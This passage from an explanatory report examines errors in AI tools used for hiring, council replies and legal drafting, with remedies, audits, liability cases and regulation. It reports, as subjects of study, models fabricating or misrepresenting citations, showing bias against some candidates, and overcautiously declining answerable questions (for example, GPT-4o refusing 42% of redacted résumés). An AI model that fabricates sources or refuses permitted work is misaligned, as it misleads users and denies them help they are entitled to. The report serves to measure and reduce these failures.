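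People who saw answers from an accurate algorithm also became more accurate themselves. The face task was quick and deliberately ambiguous, so people reading a full application may be harder to sway. For a feedback loop to form at work, a developer would also have to train its tool on decisions that the tool had influenced. The plaintiffs in *Mobley* make a related allegation, that Workday trains its tools on employers' existing workforces, which the company disputes.

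### The case for sharing a model

Ten human recruiters would not make independent errors either. Field experiments in 30 countries have repeatedly found the same kinds of discrimination, so an applicant who escapes one prejudiced manager may well meet another. But *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* describes a pattern of repeated rejection that, to its researchers' knowledge, is distinctive to algorithmic hiring. This suggests that human recruiters' decisions coincide less, but it doesn't show that their errors do less harm, because recruiters may also make more of them.

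Sharing a model also makes errors easier to find. If detecting a half-point gap takes about 18,000 pairs of applications, ten employers with ten different tools would need 180,000 pairs in total, and most would never run the test. If they shared one model, a single audit could cover them all, though each would still have to test its own instructions. The supplier could then correct the fault for every employer at once, which would be much faster than retraining ten thousand recruiters.

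The same reach makes a bad update more dangerous. When OpenAI moved its free users from one model to the next, everyone who used ChatGPT for legal drafting was exposed to the new model's rate of invented citations, whether it was lower or higher. An audit also does little for employers and applicants who can't see the results. In June 2026 a judge ruled that Workday does not have to give the plaintiffs its bias-testing data, because attorney-client privilege protects it, according to Law360's page on *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

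## What lowers the risk, and whether it keeps up with use

Remedies can be compared by which of the three faults they reduce, by how much, and whether their cost rises with the volume of output. When a supplier corrects a fault in a shared model, every employer that uses the model benefits, however many letters or summaries it produces, whereas a council that hires another reviewer can keep up with the checking only until output grows again.

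### Withholding doubtful answers

Abstention mainly reduces fabrication. Developers can train a model to abstain, or add software that estimates how likely each answer is to be right and withholds the doubtful ones. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches at the same answer rate, because an error rate alone can mislead. In the paper's example, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first makes far fewer errors, but the second might be just as accurate if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

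Users lose out when software withholds a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues measured how often withheld answers were wrong, using three open models and three sets of factual questions. When the software decided what to withhold based on the probability that the model had assigned to its own answer, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong. The share rose to 85% with semantic entropy, a method in which the software asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and treats disagreement as a sign of doubt.

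Suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the software withholds 200 answers:

| How the software chooses what to withhold | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers lost | Error rate among the 800 answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| By the model's own probability | 118 | 82 | 23% |
| By semantic entropy | 170 | 30 | 16% |

Semantic entropy removes the most errors and loses the fewest correct answers, but it requires running the model several times for each question. As use grows, it therefore needs more computing, though not more staff time. Like other consistency checks, semantic entropy also misses errors that the model repeats.

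A separate threshold is easy to adjust, so the council could use the same model but withhold more answers about benefits than about library opening hours. Researchers disagree about whether training offers the same control. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers can tune a model's caution through the reward it gets for "I don't know", and that moderate rewards cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, mainly in larger models. But when Zhang and colleagues retrained a model with different rewards, its answer rate hardly changed.

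The simplest approach is to state the stakes in the prompt, but small models may respond to the wrong part of the instruction. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told 12 versions of small open models to abstain if their chance of being right was below 75%. On average, they abstained on 20% of the questions. When Moon added a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain", the average rose to 91%, although these models got 35% to 61% of answers right when they had to answer every question. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made almost no difference.

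Inaccurate self-assessment does not fully explain this, because the models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon gave them the probability that an answer was correct. The larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond somewhat, generally abstaining more as the stated threshold rose. Adding "answer only if you are sure" to a prompt can also suppress good answers, so it helps to count how many are lost. In a small test described in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain stopped GPT-4o from giving unsupported answers, but the model also declined about 10% of the answerable questions.

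### Web search

Search gives a model real sources to cite, so it should reduce fabrication more than misrepresentation. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models with and without web search on difficult questions about law, research, medicine and coding, each with two follow-up questions. Outside coding, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim. A claim failed if its reference was wrong or the source did not support it. Averaged over all four subjects, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate from 60% to 30% and GPT-5.2's from 54% to 38%.

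Search affected bad references and unsupported content differently. On research questions, it reduced Opus 4.5's bad references from 39% of claims to 7%, but 30% of the model's claims still lacked support in the source. GPT-5.2 had bad references in only 6% of claims but unsupported content in 52%. One reason for the unsupported content is that many papers are PDF files, which the models could not open from a link, so they could confirm that a paper existed but not read its details.

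Search did not help everywhere. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 failed on 34% of claims without search and 36% with it. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer also reappeared later in the conversation.

These models date from late 2025 and the questions are hard by design, so the rates probably overstate what ordinary users see today. Developers also have a growing incentive to deal with misrepresentation. Artificial Analysis now runs a test of legal work in which a document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

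### Instructions, redaction and internal edits

Adding an instruction to the prompt is the easiest remedy for bias, since one sentence covers any number of applications, but it is also the least reliable. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 Japanese-style résumés under male and female names. The models scored women 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. When the prompt told the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender, the gap was 0.14, a reduction that could be due to chance.

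Karvonen and Marks tested four anti-discrimination instructions in their realistic prompts, but interview rates still differed between groups by up to 15 percentage points for some combinations of model, prompt details and instruction.

Removing the name worked much better in the Japanese test, where it eliminated nearly all of the gap. The gap had to disappear because the two versions of each résumé differed only in the name, so removing it gave the model identical texts. As a side effect, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests when a placeholder replaced the name.

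Real résumés contain other clues. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 620 résumés with identical language skills that differed only in a section about community work, activities and interests. Nine models identified the candidate's ethnic or cultural background 76% of the time on average. They were always right when the clues were explicit, and right 9% to 69% of the time when the clues were faint.

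This had almost no effect on scores, and the common gap between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points out of 100. That is reassuring, but the test could reveal little about shortlisting because every candidate met all the mandatory criteria and most models shortlisted everyone. Removing a name also doesn't remove dialect, for which Törnberg found much larger gaps.

Redaction software can miss names too. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) audits a tool that suggests the order in which Dutch academic hiring committees read applications. On 300 invented CVs, the tool removed every email address, 88% of phone numbers and, at first, 92% of surnames. The name detector failed completely when a name included a middle initial, as in "Ada K. Lovelace". Fixing this raised the share of surnames removed to 97%.

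The missed names probably mattered little in this tool. Swapping the name on a CV moved its score by about 0.6 points out of 100, roughly as much as changing the phone number. The tool compares texts numerically, so the result may not apply to chatbots, which work differently.

The third approach changes the numbers inside the model. As a network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged these for texts about people from two groups, such as Black and White candidates. The difference between the averages gives a direction, u, along which the model represents race. For each new text, they moved its activations, v, to a neutral point, b, halfway between the two groups on that direction:

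v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u measures how far the activations lie along the direction. Since u has a length of one, the edit always sets this value to b, whatever the candidate's race. The rest of v stays the same, so the model can still use information about skills and experience.

In four open-weight models, this edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was a college affiliation. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point in two models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points in two versions of Google's Gemma 3. Once developers have found the direction, applying the edit to each résumé takes little computation. But it requires access to the model's internals, so a council that rents a commercial model depends on the supplier to make the edit.

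Karvonen and Marks found the direction in invented scenarios and then tested it on real résumés, which is some evidence that the edit carries over to new tasks. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), however, describes earlier research in which a similar edit showed little sign of working across tasks, though the paper's own method did work across them. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that information about a trait can be mixed up with information relevant to the task, and that incomplete removal can give a false sense of protection. The edited model therefore still needs a paired audit on the employer's own task.

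### Checking references and checking claims

A reference checker extracts each reference from a document and splits it into parts such as title, authors and year. It then searches scholarly databases and flags references with no match or only a partial one. The five tools that Badalova and Mayr tested differed widely in how often they missed faulty references and flagged correct ones. The faulty references in the test included some to invented works and some with wrong authors or broken identifiers.

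| Tool | Faulty references missed, of 33 | Sound references flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 1 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 2 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 4 | 28 |
| HalRef | 9 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 15 | 20 |

At these rates, a paper with 40 sound references would get between 11 and 30 false warnings. The sample is small, and documents with cleaner references should get fewer. False warnings come partly from faulty PDF extraction and gaps in the databases, which the tools' makers can reduce. For now, someone has to check each warning, so staff time still grows with the number of documents, although more slowly than if people looked up every reference.

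A reference checker cannot tell whether a source supports a claim, because it never compares the two. Fan and colleagues give an example in which a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but wrote that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". In fact, the paper requires that the correct answers not change over time. A reference checker would still pass the reference, because a search for the title would find the paper.

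Checking whether a source supports a claim takes more work. Fan and colleagues built a program that splits an answer into separate claims, fetches the full text of each cited source where it can, selects the most relevant passages, and uses a model to judge whether they support the claim. The program matched the joint judgment of two people 97% of the time on whether a reference was correct, and 88% of the time on whether the content had support. The two people had agreed with each other about 93% of the time on both questions.

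The program saves a lot of staff time. People took around ten hours to check ten answers, which together contained just over 120 claims. The program's web searches for ten answers cost about 11 cents, plus the cost of running the model. At that price, checks on misrepresentation could keep up with almost any growth in use.

Accuracy is the bigger obstacle. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and that a program misclassifies 12% of both supported and unsupported claims. It would find 44 of the 50 but also flag 114 supported claims, so nearly three-quarters of its warnings would be false. People would still only have to read 158 claims instead of 1,000. But the program would not detect bias, and it could miss an omitted qualification if the passages it selected did not include it.

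### Spending limited review time well

An organisation that cannot review everything can check a random sample. Suppose the council sends 4,000 AI-drafted replies a month and 4% contain an error. A random sample of 300 would include about 12 replies with errors, and an officer who catches 90% of them would find about 11. The council could then estimate that between 2% and 6% of all replies contain an error that such a check would catch. At £5 a check, the sample costs £1,500, compared with £20,000 to check everything.

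Precision depends almost entirely on sample size. If output grew to 16,000 replies, 300 checks would measure the error rate about as well as before, so the cost of checking per reply would fall by three-quarters. But checking a sample corrects few errors. In this example, about 149 of the 160 errors would still reach residents. Sampling can show that the tool has become worse or that staff are using it for something it does badly, but it only reduces harm if someone acts on the result.

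Reviewing the riskiest work prevents more harm than reviewing at random, for the same effort. In the earlier example, 900 routine replies have a 1% error rate and lose £10 per error, while 100 benefits replies have a 10% error rate and lose £500 per error. If officers catch 90% of the errors in the replies they review, checking the 100 benefits replies prevents £4,500 of harm. Checking 100 replies at random prevents about £460, less than the £500 the checks cost. The council should still sample some routine replies, because it may be wrong about what is routine.

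A model's uncertainty can be a poor guide to which cases people should review. Mohammadi and colleagues simulated a committee that labelled 120 CVs to train a sorting tool. The committee had to read 82% of the pile to find nearly all the good candidates when it labelled the CVs the tool was least sure about, and 69% when it labelled CVs at random. Most of the CVs the tool was unsure about came from weak candidates whom the committee could otherwise have skipped. An office looking for errors has a different aim, but it too should measure whether the flagged cases are worth reading.

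The council could apply the same statistics before use grows by introducing the tool in stages. It could check every reply at first and expand use only if no more than three of the first 300 are faulty. If officers find every error, a tool with a 0.5% error rate would pass about 93% of the time, and one with a 3% error rate about 2% of the time. A trial of only 20 replies would turn up no errors more than half the time, even with a 3% error rate. The council would have to repeat the test when the supplier changes the model or staff start a new kind of task.

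Arithmetic and general good practice support sampling and staged introduction, but they do not show how many errors these measures stop in real offices. The evidence for warnings is more direct, because doctors in a randomised trial did better when they saw how accurate the model was and how doubtful each recommendation was. The evidence for training is weaker. Doctors with 20 hours of training on AI still followed deliberately bad advice, although the trial had no untrained group and so could not measure the training's effect. Disclosure may prompt people to look more closely, but employees have a reason to avoid it if their managers trust them less afterwards.

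### Who pays when a generated statement is false

Courts have started to reject the argument that users should check what a company's chatbot tells them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case before a Canadian tribunal, the airline's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a discounted bereavement fare after booking. Air Canada admitted that this was misleading but argued that the chatbot had also linked to the correct information, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The tribunal still found negligent misrepresentation, which means failing to take reasonable care that a statement is accurate, according to Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024). GZERO Media's *Keeping your promises* quotes the tribunal as writing that a company is responsible for "all the information on its website".

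In June 2026, a Munich court rejected a similar argument from Google, that users can check for themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. Google's AI Overview had falsely accused two publishing companies of shady business practices, and the court ordered Google to remove the statements and keep them from returning, according to *Google is held liable for false information from its AI* (2026). The order may be hard to follow, because a model can produce the same accusation in new words. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcome the court's view that the summaries are Google's own statements.

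The law is less settled in the US. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over an AI Overview that falsely reported a lawsuit against the company by the state's attorney general. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts, and it is seeking more than $100 million. In January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to a state court, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

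Liability for defamation usually depends on what the speaker knew or whether they were careless, but a model has no state of mind. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* suggests that courts may instead ask whether the company was reckless in designing or deploying the model, or failed to correct a false statement after someone reported it. That would give companies more reason to handle complaints quickly than to prevent the first error.

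Liability can make it worthwhile for an organisation to run checks it would otherwise skip. In the earlier council example, a £5 check saved the council only £3.60 at an error rate of 4%, because residents bore £200 of the cost of each error. If the council had to compensate at least one in five of the affected residents, the check would pay for itself. But residents can claim only if they discover the error and can prove what it cost them. Someone whose case summary left out a symptom may never find out, and an applicant can seldom prove bias from a single rejection.

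Insurance affects these incentives too. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability cover. A company with such an exclusion has more reason to prevent errors because it would have to pay for them itself. But a small company might be unable to pay, which would leave the victim with nothing. The exclusion also removes an insurer's reason to ask for sampling results before it sets a price.

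### Duties before anything goes wrong

The EU's AI Act will place duties on suppliers of high-risk AI whether or not a victim sues. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing claims for public benefits. Suppliers will have to manage risks, keep technical records, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and design each system so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias.

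The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. If use in Europe grows as fast as the share of US businesses using AI, it will be about 50% higher when the hiring duties begin. The delay gives suppliers time to prepare, but it also means many organisations will have built their routines around these tools before the duties apply.

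In the US, the rules on automated hiring vary by state and city. Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use certain tools to commission a bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. Since January 2026 Illinois has barred employers from using AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect, and has required them to tell people when they use it in employment decisions. California's rules, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to automated hiring and require employers to keep related records for four years. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect.

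New York's audit compares outcomes by sex and by race or ethnicity, so it shares the weaknesses of the four-fifths rule and can miss a penalty for dialect, age or disability. A paired audit would avoid the rule's weaknesses and could also cover those three traits.

The best argument for mandatory reporting is that voluntary reporting has left large gaps. Saeri and colleagues compare AI reporting with greenhouse gas reporting, which was inconsistent until common standards arrived. When the UK made listed companies report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to similar European companies. AI errors are harder to measure than emissions, so a reporting duty may achieve less, but companies would at least have to measure what their checks catch in order to publish it.

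However, these duties can burden tools that do little harm. The sorting tool that Mohammadi and colleagues audited rejects nobody, and the likely alternative is sorting alphabetically or by order of arrival. It still falls into the EU's high-risk class, though Mohammadi and colleagues place it at the mild end. A large supplier can spread the cost of documents and audits over thousands of customers, but a small one may give up on its product. Strict liability could also lead companies to withhold useful answers from people who have nobody else to ask.

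Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that regulating mainly for accuracy may also lead people to rely on AI uncritically, because a system that is usually right seems more authoritative. The experiments on automation bias make this plausible. That is a reason to test how people use a system as well as how accurate it is, but it does not justify accepting less accurate systems.

Some of these duties would keep up with use better than others. A supplier can audit a hiring tool for bias, or plant errors in its output to see what reviewers catch, and the cost depends little on how many people apply. Having a person approve every output costs more as the number of outputs grows, and that person may follow the tool anyway. Lawmakers who want to limit the burden on useful tools could therefore require regular tests of all high-risk systems, but individual review only for decisions where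 an error would be serious and the reviewer has enough information to notice it.
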